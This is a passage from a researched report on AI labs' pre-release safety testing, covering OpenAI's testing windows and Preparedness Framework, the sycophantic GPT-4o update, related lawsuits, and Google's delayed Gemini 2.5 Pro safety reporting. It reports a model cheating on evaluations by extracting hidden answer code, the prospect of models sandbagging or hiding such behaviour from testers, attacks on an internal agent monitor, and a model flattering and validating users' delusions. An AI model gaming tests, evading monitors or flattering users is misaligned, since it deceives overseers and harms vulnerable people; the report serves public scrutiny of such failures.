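The formula also assumes that the test conversations resemble real ones and that somebody notices the behaviour when it occurs. At five minutes per conversation, a person would need 2,500 hours to read all 30,000, more than a year of full-time work. A second AI model could grade them much faster, but its designers would have to know what it should look for.

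OpenAI's main defence, automation, is strongest here. Once a team has written a test, computers can run it on every new checkpoint and mark the answers overnight. Some of the six months spent testing GPT-4 probably went into working out how to test such a model at all, and later teams could reuse that work. A fall in testing time is therefore partly a sign of progress.

Automation saves much less time on tests that depend on people or on the physical world. A laboratory study of whether a model helps novices takes as long as the laboratory work. For o3, OpenAI compared the model's answers on laboratory procedures with those of 19 scientists with doctorates, and had a biosecurity expert check the automated grading of another test. OpenAI can reuse such comparisons, but it needs new ones when the old tests become too easy for its models. It wrote that one of its biological-risk tests was already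 "reaching saturation", meaning the test could no longer distinguish well between strong models.

A lab also needs time to fix what the testers find. Retraining a model to remove one fault can introduce another, so the testers have to repeat their tests on the new version. For the rare behaviour above, that means another 30,000 conversations. If none of them contains the fault, the testers can be about 95% confident that it now occurs less than once in 10,000. If the first results arrive the day before launch, the company has to delay, fall back on an older model or release the new one with the fault.

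But Charnock and colleagues point out that a model may change so much during a longer testing window that outside testers' results no longer describe the version the public gets. The Financial Times' sources wanted both more time and tests on the final version. A lab can provide both only if it stops changing the model and waits, which puts it at a disadvantage when rivals are about to release theirs.

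### The April 2025 Preparedness Framework

OpenAI published the second version of its Preparedness Framework on 15 April 2025, five days after the Financial Times article and a day before it released o3. The *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers only "severe harm", defined as thousands of deaths or serious injuries, or economic losses in the hundreds of billions of dollars. OpenAI tracks three kinds of ability that could lead to such harm: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement (the ability to speed up AI research).

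Testing has two stages. OpenAI first runs automated tests, which it calls scalable evaluations, on every model within scope. It decides in advance what score would suggest that a model has reached the "High" or "Critical" threshold. Staff compile the results in a Capabilities Report for the Safety Advisory Group, which can decide that the model has crossed a threshold, decide that it hasn't, or ask for a "deep dive". A deep dive may include expert red teaming, laboratory studies or tests by outsiders. If the model has crossed a threshold, the group also reviews the planned safeguards and makes a recommendation to OpenAI's leaders.

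The framework is therefore designed to allow speed. If a model scores low enough on the automated tests, the advisers may recommend no further action. OpenAI promises third-party testing of a model's abilities only if it thinks the release warrants deeper testing, and then only "when available and feasible". The framework sets no minimum number of days for any stage. OpenAI explained in *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) that it could now improve models more often, sometimes without a major new training run, and needed tests that could keep up with this "faster cadence".

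This is a sensible way to use scarce expert time as long as the automated tests reliably identify dangerous models. OpenAI accepts that any one attempt at elicitation gives only a lower bound on what a model can do. The Safety Advisory Group decided that o3 did not reach High in any category, but OpenAI wrote that its models were "on the cusp" of meaningfully helping novices create known biological threats. Because the models were so close to the threshold, a few more weeks of elicitation could plausibly have changed the decision.

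OpenAI also removed persuasion from the tracked categories because it did not fit the new definition of severe harm. The company said it would deal with political manipulation through its usage rules and investigations of misuse. Fortune (2025) reported criticism of this change and of OpenAI's statement that "we may adjust our requirements" if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards.

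The full framework is narrower than that phrase suggests. It lets OpenAI change the level of safeguards it requires in the area concerned, such as cybersecurity, but doesn't mention shortening tests. OpenAI must first "rigorously confirm" that a rival has developed or released such a system. It must also judge that lower safeguards would not meaningfully increase the overall risk, and acknowledge the change publicly. Its own safeguards must remain more protective than the rival's, and it must share information to support that claim.

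There is a reasonable argument for such a clause. Safeguards also block some requests from legitimate users, such as biologists and security engineers. If anyone who wants dangerous help can get it from a rival's model, strict safeguards at OpenAI prevent less harm than before but still block just as many legitimate requests.

Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute, was among the critics. The objection is that the clause ties OpenAI's standards to those of its least careful competitor. Suppose, with invented numbers, that OpenAI's safeguards stop 99% of dangerous requests and a rival releases an equally capable model whose safeguards stop 50%. OpenAI could weaken its safeguards until they stop only 60% and still be more protective than the rival. A third lab with the same rule could then make the same cut, and the public would be less protected even though both labs' safeguards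 still stopped more than the rival's.

OpenAI wrote the condition about staying more protective to avoid "a race to the bottom on safety", and the condition about overall risk might rule out such a large cut. But OpenAI would judge that risk itself, when it had a commercial reason to find it small. Outsiders can much more easily check whether OpenAI keeps its promise to announce any change, which makes that promise the most useful of the conditions. The clause may not last in this form, since OpenAI was rewriting the framework by August 2026, according to *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026).

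### Outside testers' access after o3

OpenAI gave outside testers more access to its models after o3. For GPT-5, released in August 2025, METR could examine the model's reasoning, the text it writes while working towards an answer. OpenAI also answered an "assurance checklist" of questions about whether the results might be misleading. METR's *Progress Report* (2025) called the evaluation "a big step forward", partly because the reasoning helped METR establish that GPT-5 was unlikely to be underperforming on purpose.

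Early in 2026 OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Meta took part in a pilot study of the risks from AI agents inside their companies. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) covers a four-week window in which each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their raw reasoning. In October 2026 METR reported that one of its employees and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety group, had spent three weeks attacking OpenAI's system for monitoring its internal agents and had found several new vulnerabilities.

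Short windows remained common across the industry for testing a particular model before its release, which these longer exercises did not do. Charnock and colleagues wrote in January 2026 that evaluators still typically got days rather than weeks. Under the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which came after o3's release, at least 20 business days is appropriate for most model evaluations. Anthropic gave outside evaluators a week or less with Claude Sonnet 4.5, so the problem is not unique to OpenAI.

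METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026 suggests that more time would not have solved every problem. OpenAI gave METR the final checkpoint, a version without the usual safety restrictions, and the raw reasoning. METR tried to estimate the model's "time horizon", which is how long a person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. But the model cheated more often than any public model METR had tested in the same set-up. In one case it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer.

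METR (2026) estimated about 11 hours when it counted cheating as failure, and over 270 hours when it counted cheating as success. Excluding the attempts with cheating gave 71 hours, with a 95% interval from 13 to 11,400. METR considered none of these a robust measurement. It still concluded that the model did not reach the Critical threshold for self-improvement, based partly on other test scores that OpenAI had shared and on the general trend.

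More runs would have narrowed the statistical uncertainty, but would not have settled what should count as success. METR also warned that future models might learn to hide such behaviour, and that outsiders could not rule this out through pre-release testing without deep access to the lab's internal systems. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* reports that Apollo Research, which also had early access, found GPT-5.6 Sol far less likely than GPT-5.5 to say it was being tested. The model may have been worse at recognising tests, or it may have recognised them but mentioned them less often.

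OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve METR's post. METR said that it hadn't changed any conclusions as a result, but acknowledged that OpenAI could legally have blocked those that depended on confidential information. METR did report having too little time to test o3, but readers can't be certain that an evaluator working under these terms would always be able to tell them.

### How far the evidence settles the dispute

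Johannes Heidecke, OpenAI's head of safety systems, told the Financial Times that the company balanced speed and thoroughness well. OpenAI said that no agreed standard required steps such as fine-tuning, and that it followed best practice and documented its methods openly. It also said that automation had made its tests more efficient and, according to Windows Central, had let it reduce the time for testing. The two sides therefore seem to agree that testing time fell and to disagree about whether that made the tests worse.

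The public evidence can't settle that disagreement. Someone would have to spend several months testing o3 again to see what the original testers missed. It would also help if OpenAI published, for each release, when it stopped changing the model, which tests it ran on that version, how many hours experts spent on them and what it changed as a result. The o3 card contains some of this, enough to show that the anonymous sources were broadly right about early checkpoints and fine-tuning. It doesn't show how long OpenAI's own staff had for testing, so the claim that they had "just days" still rests on testimony, though eight people are a good number for a claim of this kind.

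Most of the people in this dispute agreed about what good testing requires. For GPT-4o, the preparedness team told the company's leaders in April that time would be tight. The leaders agreed to a fallback plan and kept the release date. More or better researchers could have done more in the one week of testing, but they would not have had more time.

In August 2026, OpenAI did delay a model, called Astra, over concerns that hackers could use it to overwhelm human defenders, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). After more tests, the company concluded that Astra was its first model to reach the Critical threshold for cybersecurity, as it announced in *Path to Astra*. Early evidence had already alarmed the company in that case. A short testing window is more dangerous when the first results look reassuring, because nobody has an obvious reason to ask for more time.

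## April and May 2025: the GPT-4o update that flattered users

In April 2025, OpenAI tested an update to GPT-4o, the default model in ChatGPT. A year earlier, the company had compressed the same model's catastrophic-risk tests into one week. The update did well in OpenAI's tests, and the users who tried it liked it, but some of the company's experts thought it felt wrong. OpenAI released it anyway and began to withdraw it four days later.

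The fault was sycophancy, a model's tendency to please or agree with the user at the expense of truth or the user's interest. OpenAI wrote that, besides flattering people, the updated model had a habit of "validating doubts, fueling anger, urging impulsive actions". *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times investigation that drew on interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees, gives a harmless example. A user mockingly asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, and ChatGPT answered that it "has potential". A similar answer could seriously harm someone about to put their savings into the cafe, or someone who believed that strangers were spying on them.

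### From rollout to rollback

OpenAI began rolling out the update on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. Sam Altman announced on X that the company had "improved both intelligence and personality". Users started complaining right away. OpenAI monitored feedback over the weekend and by Sunday could see that the model was not behaving as intended.

Late on 27 April, OpenAI staff changed the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before each conversation. The change was quick because it needed no retraining, but OpenAI expected it to remove only "much of" the harm. On 28 April, staff began restoring an earlier version of GPT-4o, which took about 24 hours. The faulty version had been in general use for about four days.

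OpenAI published two explanations. In the first, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company wrote that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and that 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week. The second, published on 2 May, was much more detailed. Simon Willison, an independent developer who had called the first post "relatively thin", compared the second to a good postmortem, the report that engineers write after a service fails.

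### How the training rewarded flattery

OpenAI's engineers usually develop many small changes to a model, test each separately, and then combine them into one update. The April update included changes meant to make better use of user feedback, ChatGPT's memory of past conversations, and newer data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own.

One of the changes added a reward signal to post-training, based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of answers. The signal is often useful, since a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. But people may press thumbs-up because an answer flatters them. OpenAI concluded that the changes had together weakened its primary reward signal, which "had been holding sycophancy in check".

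OpenAI did not say how much weight each signal had, so the numbers here are invented. Suppose that a user shows ChatGPT a weak business plan, and the model writes an honest answer and a flattering one. The primary signal gives the honest answer 0.9 and the flattering one 0.6. The user-approval signal gives them 0.4 and 0.95. If *w* is the share of the total weight that goes to approval, the combined scores are:

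honest answer = 0.9 × (1 − *w*) + 0.4 × *w* = 0.9 − 0.5*w*

flattering answer = 0.6 × (1 − *w*) + 0.95 × *w* = 0.6 + 0.35*w*

The two answers score the same when 0.85*w* = 0.3, or *w* is about 35%. If *w* is lower, the honest answer scores higher and training makes such answers more common, but if *w* is higher, training favours flattery even though the primary signal still ranks the two answers correctly.

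Changes that are safe separately can still fail when combined. Suppose, with the same numbers, that two teams each propose moving 20% of the weight to user approval. With either change alone, the honest answer wins by 0.80 to 0.67, so each team would be right that its own change was safe. With both, approval has 40% of the weight and the flattering answer wins by 0.74 to 0.70.

The OpenAI case was more complicated than this, because the update also involved memory and newer data, which are not reward signals. OpenAI called its explanation an "early assessment", and said it had seen memory make sycophancy worse in some cases but had no evidence of a broad effect. It is also unclear how new the use of thumbs-up data was. In its first post, OpenAI described such feedback as a normal part of how it teaches its models, but in its second it called the April signal "additional". Hill and Valentino-DeVries's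 reporting in the Times still supports the main point. They reported that the teams that examined the update found they had given too much weight to exchanges that users liked.

### What each check missed

For this update, engineers made many versions of GPT-4o and kept the few that scored best on intelligence and safety. OpenAI released the version known internally as HH.

OpenAI first ran HH through its automated tests, and HH generally did well. But none of the tests OpenAI required before a release specifically measured sycophancy, so good results were only weak evidence that HH wasn't sycophantic.

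Such a test isn't hard to build. A tester can ask a model to comment on the same essay twice, saying once that they love it and once that they hate it. The two assessments should be similar, since the essay is the same. The tester can also ask a factual question, reply "Are you sure?" to a correct answer, and count how often the model changes its answer.

OpenAI then ran A/B tests, which compare how different groups of users react to different versions. Users preferred HH's answers and were more likely to return to it every day, according to four employees who spoke to the Times. OpenAI gave users' positive reactions as its reason for launching, but the tests were not a fully independent check on the training, because OpenAI had trained the model on thumbs-up data and also looked at thumbs-up ratings, among other results, in the tests. A model that had learned to please people too much would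 be expected to do well in them.

Averages can also hide serious harm to a few people. Suppose 100,000 people try an update and it harms 100 of them. If each person gives one rating and all 100 press thumbs-down, the approval rate falls by at most 0.1 percentage points. A small gain among everyone else would outweigh that. And someone whose delusions a chatbot has encouraged may well press thumbs-up instead.

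Only the last check caught the problem. OpenAI's Model Behavior team, which handles ChatGPT's tone, tried HH and said it felt off, according to a member of the team. HH was too eager to keep conversations going and praised users extravagantly.

The two accounts differ on how clearly these experts identified the problem. OpenAI wrote that sycophancy "wasn't explicitly flagged" in the hands-on testing and that some testers were more worried about tone and style. But three employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the team had created a channel on Slack, the company's messaging system, to discuss sycophancy before the launch. By their account, the people whose job was to judge the model's manner had correctly named the fault, whereas OpenAI's account suggests only a vaguer concern. Both accounts could be true if nobody turned the discussion into a formal finding. OpenAI itself acknowledged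 that staff had been discussing the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o "for a while".

OpenAI said it had to choose between good test results and its experts' "subjective flags", and that it chose the results. Neither account says who made the final decision. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, was overseeing the update. By then, his team had come to treat how often people came back each day or week as an important measure.

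Willison thought the biggest mistake was to trust the automated tests and A/B results over the experts. That seems right, although it is easier to say afterwards. Experienced testers must often feel that something is slightly off about a new model, and a company that stopped every time would release very little. But instead of ignoring the testers or cancelling the update, OpenAI could have taken a few days to turn their complaint into a simple test of the sort described above and then looked at the score.

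### What researchers already knew

OpenAI's staff had worried about related problems for years. In 2020 Gretchen Krueger, a policy researcher there, tested how the company's technology answered questions about eating disorders and suicidal thoughts, and found that it sometimes gave disturbing, detailed guidance. At the time the company was debating whether to let Replika, an app for creating AI companions, use its models. Krueger told the Times that training chatbots to keep people coming back carried risks, and that some of the harm to users "was not only foreseeable, it was foreseen".

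Sycophancy was also a known research subject. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that a researcher described the risk of "sycophant models" in 2021 and that Anthropic had developed a test for sycophancy by 2022.

Eighteen months before the update, Sharma, Tong, Korbak and colleagues published the most relevant study, *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023). They tested five leading AI assistants on four kinds of task and found sycophancy in all five. They also examined the human judgements that developers use to train such assistants. People were more likely to prefer an answer that matched their own views, and they sometimes preferred a convincing sycophantic answer to a correct one. These findings were good reason to expect that thumbs-up data would favour flattery.

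By April 2025, OpenAI had also written an instruction against sycophancy into its Model Spec, the document that sets out how its models should behave. It had staff studying emotional reliance on chatbots. In the autumn of 2024, some of its safety researchers had worked with a team at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) on a survey of more than 4,000 ChatGPT users and a month-long study of 981 people. On average, the people who used ChatGPT most had the worst mental and social outcomes. This doesn't show that ChatGPT caused those outcomes, since lonely or unwell people may use it more. But it was a reason to be careful about treating daily use as a sign of success.

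OpenAI admitted that these research efforts "haven't yet become part of the deployment process". According to the Times, a test for sycophancy was in development but was not ready in time. More researchers might have finished it sooner. The more basic problem was that OpenAI had published a rule against sycophancy and then approved updates without measuring whether its models followed it.

### The case for OpenAI's response

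OpenAI's best defence is that it found the fault, reversed the update and explained itself within about eight days. Few companies publish such a detailed account of a mistake, and without it the reward-signal problem might never have become public. The episode is also some evidence for OpenAI's policy of iterative deployment, because hundreds of millions of users can expose in two days a fault that a small group of testers has missed.

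In this case, though, some testers had noticed the fault. Users were also unusually helpful in exposing it, because HH flattered them so crudely that many found it ridiculous. A milder version might have pleased them and given them no reason to complain.

OpenAI said the version it restored had "more balanced responses". According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries in the Times, this was a version from late March, known internally as GG. The company didn't want to go back further, because GG was better than earlier versions at mathematics, science and coding. But Altman wrote on X that "the last couple of" updates had made ChatGPT too sycophantic, which would include GG. If the Times is right, the rollback removed the worst of the sycophancy but left hundreds of millions of people with a model that OpenAI's chief executive considered too flattering.

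In March, before the update, Altman and other leaders received a wave of emails from people who said that ChatGPT understood them as no person ever had and was revealing mysteries of the universe. Altman asked some of his deputies to look into it. At the time, the company's investigators were searching conversations for fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation, but not yet for psychological distress. OpenAI could therefore react within days to a fault that users complained about in public, but it had little means of noticing one that showed up only in private conversations.

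### Users in distress

The Times found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine of them went to hospital, and three died. These cases don't measure the effect of the April update, since HH was available for only a few days and the newspaper's examples run through the spring and summer. They also don't show how common such crises are, because reporters looked for them and had no comparison group. They do suggest that sycophancy could be more than an annoyance. For example, ChatGPT told a corporate recruiter in Toronto that he had invented a formula that would break the internet, and advised him to warn national security agencies.

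In October 2025, OpenAI published *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations*, with its own estimates of the share of weekly users whose conversations showed three kinds of warning sign. The company also had psychiatrists and psychologists compare answers from its newest version of GPT-5 with GPT-4o's on difficult conversations.

| Warning sign | Share of weekly users | Undesired answers from the new GPT-5, compared with GPT-4o |
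|---|---|---|
| Possible psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 39% fewer |
| Explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 52% fewer |
| Possible heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 42% fewer |

ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users by then, so 0.07% would be about 560,000 people and 0.15% about 1.2 million. Some people may be counted in more than one row.

Many people have such symptoms whether or not they use a chatbot, and OpenAI did not estimate how many cases ChatGPT had caused or made worse. It also produced these figures after GPT-5 had replaced GPT-4o as the default model, so they don't measure how many people were in distress in April.

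Rare conditions are also hard to count. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 30 of every 100,000 users show signs of psychosis or mania and that an automated detector finds 24 of them. If it also wrongly flags one in 2,000 of the other users, or about 50 people, it would flag about 74 in total (0.07%), and two-thirds of those would be false positives. The true figures could be higher or lower than OpenAI's estimates, and the company acknowledged that it had to tolerate some false positives and that its estimates could change materially as its methods improved.

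The comparison with GPT-4o is more useful, because clinicians judged both models' answers to the same kinds of conversation. Any two clinicians agreed only 71–77% of the time, but a fall of 39–52% is so large that it probably reflects a real improvement. OpenAI's automated scores rose even more. On deliberately difficult mental-health conversations, the new version followed the company's guidelines 92% of the time, compared with 27% for the August version of GPT-5. But OpenAI used those guidelines both to train the model and to score it, so the increase partly shows that the model had learned to meet the test's criteria.

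Outsiders also found improvement. Common Sense Media, a nonprofit that reviews technology for families, worked with psychiatrists at Stanford University and found GPT-5 better than GPT-4o at detecting mental health problems. Nina Vasan, who directs the Stanford lab involved, told the Times that GPT-5 still could not detect harmful patterns over a long conversation. This criticism matters because many of the worst reported cases involved people who talked to ChatGPT for hours a day. OpenAI said it had made its safeguards in long conversations more reliable.

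### The lawsuits

The best-known case concerns Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California who died by suicide in April 2025. His parents sued OpenAI in August, alleging that ChatGPT systematically isolated him from the people close to him and became his "suicide coach". Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025) described the suit as the first of its kind against the company. OpenAI denies causing his death. According to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide* (2025), the company told the court that ChatGPT had directed him to seek help more than 100 times, and that he had told it his suicidal thoughts began several years before he used it.

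The dates rule out a link between this case and the April update, though people sometimes connect them. Malik's *OpenAI Pushes Back In Teen Suicide Lawsuit* reports that Raine died on 11 April, two weeks before OpenAI released HH. He had begun talking to ChatGPT about suicide in March, and GG came out late that month. A court could still consider whether earlier versions of GPT-4o were too agreeable, or whether their safeguards failed in long conversations. After the suit, OpenAI acknowledged that its safeguards could "degrade" in such conversations.

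On 3 February 2026, Judge Stephen Murphy of San Francisco Superior Court coordinated twelve similar California cases so that one judge could handle their common questions (*Order Re*, 2026). OpenAI supported the move, and Raine's father opposed it. The order paused all twelve cases until the judicial authorities had assigned a judge. The lawyers who asked for coordination allege that OpenAI designed ChatGPT to foster psychological dependency through means including "heightened sycophancy", memory of intimate details and a human-like manner.

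The coordinated cases were still at an early stage in August 2026. MLex's *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (2026) reported that Judge Ethan Schulman had appointed the plaintiffs' lead lawyers. Courthouse News' *OpenAI can't duck federal claims over murder-suicide tied to ChatGPT* reported that the judge in a separate federal case had refused to make the plaintiff wait for a related state case to finish. That ruling did not decide whether OpenAI was at fault.

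On 14 October 2026, the attorneys general of eight states, including Arizona, Iowa and West Virginia, filed further suits against OpenAI, separately but with largely the same text. The states' main claim is that the company made unfounded promises of safety, according to *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026). The states cite the sycophancy of some OpenAI models as evidence that the company tried to manipulate users and keep them engaged, and they accuse it of not keeping its pledge to give safety research more computing power. Private plaintiffs filed another four suits in San Francisco that day. One concerns the death of a 15-year-old, according to Tech Justice Law (2026), which represents the plaintiffs.

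The public evidence fits carelessness better than a plan to manipulate people. OpenAI did measure how often users returned, and HH did better on that measure. But its Model Spec discouraged sycophancy, and the company withdrew the update within days even though A/B tests had suggested people would use it more. Lawsuits could change this conclusion, because courts can make each side hand over internal documents. Messages in the Model Behavior team's Slack channel, for instance, would show how clearly staff had described the problem before the launch.

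### Which promises OpenAI kept

In its post of 2 May, OpenAI promised to add tests for sycophancy to its release process, and it seems to have done so. The system card for GPT-5, released in August 2025, reported a sycophancy score of 0.052 for the main model and 0.145 for the latest GPT-4o, where lower is better. It also reported that in early trials sycophantic answers had become 69% less common among free users and 75% less common among paying users. OpenAI had used a sycophancy score as a reward signal in GPT-5's training. In the invented example above, this would lower the flattering answer's score directly, instead of relying on the primary signal to outweigh users' approval.

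In October, OpenAI added emotional reliance and mental health emergencies other than suicide to the standard safety tests for future models. This made a subject its researchers had been studying since 2024 part of the release process. The company also kept its promise to let users choose among several ChatGPT personalities.

OpenAI's most important promise was to stop a launch over a behaviour problem even when the A/B results looked good and the only evidence against it was its experts' judgement. This is much harder to check. A published sycophancy score shows that the company runs the test, but not that a bad score would stop a release, and outsiders might never hear about an update cancelled for this reason. The promise of an extra trial with volunteers "in some cases" is too vague to check.

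OpenAI has gradually withdrawn GPT-4o. GPT-5 replaced it as the default model in August 2025, and OpenAI told outside developers that their access to the ChatGPT version of GPT-4o would end on 16 February 2026, according to Ground News' *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT Users Lost Touch with Reality*. That date did not apply to people using ChatGPT itself.

Some users complained that GPT-5 was colder than the old model and that they felt they had lost a friend. In October 2025 Turley declared a "Code Orange" and told all employees that OpenAI faced its greatest competitive pressure ever, according to four employees who spoke to Hill and Valentino-DeVries. He wrote that the safer version wasn't connecting with users. His message linked to a memo whose goals included increasing daily users by 5% before the end of the year.

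## March 2025 to October 2026: late safety reports, from Gemini 2.5 Pro to Gemini 4

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro, its most capable model at the time, without a model card, a month before OpenAI released the update that made GPT-4o flatter users. OpenAI later explained which test it had been missing, but outsiders couldn't tell what Google had tested, because Google published no card for three weeks and no detailed results for almost five.

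### The documents Google published

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March 2025, according to TIME. Within days it offered the model to all its free users, hundreds of millions of people, and wrote on X that it wanted to get the model "into more people's hands asap". On 2 April a spokesperson told Nolan and Kahn that a safety report was "forthcoming".

The first card appeared on 16 April. Kahn and Nolan (2025), in *Google released safety risks report of Gemini 2.5 Pro*, put it at six pages, though TIME counted eight. Kevin Bankston, an adviser at the Center for Democracy and Technology, a Washington think tank, called it "meager" and pointed out that it had no results from red teaming, such as attempts to trick the model into explaining how to make a biological weapon. Dataconomy reported that the card also didn't mention Google's Frontier Safety Framework. Readers therefore couldn't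 know whether Google had applied it to its best model.

Google added detailed results on 28 April and revised the card again on 9 May. A longer report seems to have followed in late June (Nolan, 2025, *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of ‘breach of trust’*).

| Date in 2025 | What Google published | Safety tests | Outside testers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 March | the model, with no card | none reported | none named |
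| 16 April | first card, six or eight pages | a brief section, without the Frontier Safety Framework | none named |
| 28 April | 17-page card | detailed results, including on hacking | mentioned but not named |
| 9 May | card revised to cover a new version of the model | some hacking tests repeated | mentioned but not named |
| late June | longer report | promised as a fuller account of the whole model family | |
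| 29 August | statement to TIME | | UK AI Security Institute, Apollo Research, Dreadnode and Vaultis |

Google almost certainly added the framework to the card on 28 April. The May version has a long section on it that keeps the findings for the March model and adds short updates for the new one.

### What the tests found

The 9 May version of Google's *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025) gives results for the four areas that the framework then covered. Google concluded that the model had not reached a critical capability level in any of them.

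| Area | Tests | Result for the March version |
|---|---|---|
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | multiple-choice questions, and open questions whose answers experts judged | better answers than earlier models, but no consistent help with the hardest stages |
| Cybersecurity | challenges modelled on real attacks | solved 6 of 8 easy, 11 of 28 medium and 4 of 12 hard challenges |
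| AI research | five engineering tasks that take a skilled person several hours | well below human experts on average, with occasional strong attempts |
| Deceptive alignment, the risk that a model evades human control | tests of stealth and of understanding its own situation | solved 2 of 5 stealth and 2 of 11 situational challenges |

The hacking result was the most important. Google sets an alert threshold well below each critical level, and Gemini 2.5 Pro had reached the one for helping people carry out serious cyberattacks. At the critical level, a model would cut the cost of such an attack to a tenth or less. Google wrote that a model might reach that level within months, so it would test more often and speed up its work on safeguards. Gemini 2.5 Pro still failed most of the hard challenges, so this was not an emergency. But for almost five weeks the public was using a model that had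 triggered the alert, or would have once Google ran the test, and Google had told nobody outside the company.

The alert thresholds also let Google test less often. If a model stays below the alert, Google assumes that no model it develops before the next round of tests will reach the critical level. Let *A* be the alert threshold, *C* the critical level and *g* the most that models can improve between rounds. The assumption holds if

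A + g < C

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the alert is at 70 points and the critical level is at 100. If models gain at most 25 points between rounds, the successor to a model that scores 69 will score at most 94, which is still safe. If they can gain 40, the successor could score 109 before anyone tests it. Google calls its belief that this gain, *g*, stays small "approximate continuity", meaning that abilities don't jump suddenly as long as computing power and research effort grow gradually.

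Google relied on this reasoning twice in the spring of 2025. It wrote that its tests of Gemini 2.0 had made it confident that Gemini 2.5 would not reach a critical level. For the version it released in May, it repeated only some of the hacking tests, because the March version had stayed below the other alerts. This is a sensible way to save effort if the estimate of *g* is right. The buffer worked in this case, but the crossed alert is a mild warning about relying on this approach for long.

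In chemistry, Google gave the model multiple-choice questions but had no open-ended test of its own. It wrote in the card that outside testers covered the subject, but it did not identify them or report their results.

### Had Google finished testing before the release?

Google told Nolan and Kahn that it had carried out "internal development evaluations and assurance evaluations" before the release. As the card uses these terms, development evaluations track a model during and after training. Assurance evaluations are run by staff outside the development team, who check, among other things, whether the model breaks Google's content policies, such as those on child safety and hate speech. Google lists its Frontier Safety Framework tests separately from both.

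Read literally, the company's statement doesn't cover the tests for severe risks. Google may have released the model based on the Gemini 2.0 results and run the new tests afterwards. It may equally have had all the results in March and taken a month to write them up. The card gives no dates for the tests, so we can't tell from it which happened.

Bankston wrote that the late, thin card suggested Google "hadn't finished its safety testing", but he also considered that Google might have a new policy of holding back results until a model reached all its users. When a report is late, outsiders have only the company's word that staff ran the tests in time, though the delay doesn't prove that nobody ran them.

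Google DeepMind had enough people who could think about these risks. On 2 April, the day its spokesperson promised the report, it published *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, a paper of about 145 pages on preventing severe harm from AI as able as skilled people. Its first author, Rohin Shah, also co-wrote the team's July 2026 summary of its work. The paper sets out the case for approximate continuity, and Google cited it in the card to justify its testing schedule.

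The dates alone don't show that Google neglected its report on the model it had just released to write about the safety of future AI. A paper of this length takes many months, and the people who wrote it may have had nothing to do with the card's timing. The paper also carried less commercial risk, since it didn't reveal how a current product had performed. The coincidence does show that a lab can publish serious safety research while withholding the test results its users need, and that outsiders can infer little from the research about when they will get those results. Here the research helped determine when Google tested Gemini, but it apparently had no influence on when Google published the results.

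Google wrote in the card that its Responsibility and Safety Council, an internal governance group, had reviewed the assurance results and "made release decisions". The Future of Life Institute could establish less than this in 2026 about who at Google DeepMind could halt a release. Google did not explain in the card why it had released the model before publishing the card.

### When a model counts as deployed

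On 3 April Tulsee Doshi, then head of product for Gemini, told TechCrunch that the card was missing because the release was "experimental", according to TIME. She said Google would offer such a model in a limited way, collect feedback and improve it, then publish a card when it launched the finished version. She added that Google had already run safety tests.

Google's releases can pass through three stages, which it calls experimental, preview and general availability. On Doshi's account, a lab owes the public a report only when the trial period ends. But Google had by then given the model to all its free users. A trial on hundreds of millions of people isn't limited in any ordinary sense, even if the company does want their feedback.

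Google also changed the March model's label. Its model card first called it "Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview". In May, Google renamed it "Gemini 2.5 Pro Experimental (03-25)", explaining in a footnote that it wanted to distinguish it from the new version. Google probably had no other motive. But if the duty to report depends on the label, a company can decide when its report is due by choosing the label.

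On 29 August, 60 British parliamentarians made this objection in an open letter to Demis Hassabis, Google DeepMind's chief executive. In the letter, which the campaign group PauseAI UK (2025) published, they accused the company of a "failure to honour" its Seoul commitments. The signatories included Des Browne, a former defence secretary, and the internet campaigner Beeban Kidron. According to Nolan, they asked Google to define deployment as the moment when the public can use a model, publish safety reports on a fixed timetable, and name the outside testers for each release and the dates of their work.

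Google repeated its April denial that it had broken its commitments. A spokesperson said that outside testers, including the UK AI Security Institute, checked Google's models, and that Gemini 2.5 was "no exception". But Google also told TIME that it had shared the model with the institute only after the March release. The spokesperson's statement was accurate, though many readers would have taken it to mean that the institute had checked the model before its release.

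Google's denial is strongest on the timing of the card. Neither the White House commitments nor the Seoul ones set a deadline, and the G7 countries were similarly general in their October 2023 code of conduct, where they asked companies to report on their systems' capabilities and limits. The denial is much weaker on outside testing. In Seoul, Google had promised to explain "how, if at all, external actors" such as governments took part in assessing risks. In April it didn't answer when Nolan and Kahn asked whether the British or American institutes had tested the model. It named four outside testers to TIME five months after the release, too late to help anyone deciding whether to trust the model in its first weeks.

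There is a reasonable case for allowing some delay. If a lab must publish on launch day, its safety staff may rush their tests or spend the last days before launch polishing a document. A careful report a month later could be more useful. Some of the most serious risks also arise while a company is using a new model internally, so the public launch is a somewhat arbitrary deadline. Google was also far from the worst offender. By the time of the letter, Elon Musk's company xAI had published no safety report for Grok 4, which it had released in July.

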